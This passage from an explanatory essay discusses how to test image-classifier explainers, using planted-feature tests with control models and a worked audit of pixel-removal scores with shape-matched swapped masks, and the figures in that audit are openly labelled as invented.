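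A planted test therefore needs a second model, trained on pictures in which the same marks are unrelated to the labels. An explainer should be scored only on how much more importance it gives the marks in the first model, which relies on them, than in the second.

Planted features are also easier to find than most real ones. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that networks tend to learn backdoors as particularly strong associations. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) accepts that not every real fault resembles a backdoor and describes finding backdoors as a basic sanity check. *AttributionLab*, which uses entirely artificial data, similarly argues that its settings may look primitive but allow thorough testing before an explainer is used on real data. Treating these tests as basic checks seems right, because an explainer that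 misses one strong, isolated clue is unlikely to untangle many weak, overlapping ones. Failure is therefore informative, but success is much weaker evidence that an explainer will work on a model that combines fur, outline and background to recognise a dog.

### A worked audit

All the figures in this audit are invented. A network classifies photographs into ten equally common classes. The tester replaces the 30% of pixels that an explainer ranks highest with the mean colour, retrains the network five times and averages the results. The averages are accurate to within about half a point.

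For the shape-matched control, the tester gives each photograph the mask of another photograph chosen at random, in both the training and test sets. This preserves the size, smoothness and usual position of the holes but breaks their connection to the picture and its class.

| What the network trains and is tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full photographs | 90% |
| Random scattered pixels removed | 84% |
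| Explainer's masks, swapped between photographs | 70% |
| Explainer's masks | 62% |
| Blurred maps' masks, swapped between photographs | 64% |
| Blurred maps' masks | 57% |
| Explainer's masks alone, without pixels | 48% |

Randomly removing 30% of the pixels from the full photographs causes a drop of only 6 points. The photographs contain a lot of redundant information, so it would be hard for an explainer with scattered masks to score well here even if its explanations were correct.

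Comparing the explainer with scattered removal shows only that the explainer's masks do more damage, by 22 points. Swapped masks, which have nothing to do with the photographs they cover, already account for 14 of those points. The 22-point difference is the usual headline result, and on its own it would place this explainer far above random.

Accuracy is the remaining 8 points higher with the explainer's own masks than with swapped masks. This gain comes from matching each mask to its photograph, so the explainer does find places that contain information about the class. It is the best evidence in the table for the explainer, but it doesn't show that the explained network used those places. The true effect may be larger, because mask leakage can raise accuracy with the explainer's masks but not with the swapped ones.

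The masks alone give 48% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so the holes reveal a good deal about the class. The tester therefore can't treat the 62% as a measure of the evidence left in the photographs. The next step would be to repeat the explainer's row with a fill that hides the holes better.

Blurring a plain map improves its score by 5 points, even though blurring doesn't use the network. Each kind of map should therefore be compared with its own swapped masks, which gives margins of 8 points for the plain map and 7 for the blurred one. This comparison removes the blurred map's advantage, so its better score came from the shape of its holes.

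Suppose a second explainer leaves 58% accuracy, 4 points better than the first. The difference is well outside the random variation between runs, but it is smaller than the 5 points gained by blurring alone. Many papers would still report it as an improvement. If the second explainer's swapped masks leave 65%, its margin is 7 points, and the tester has no reason to prefer it.
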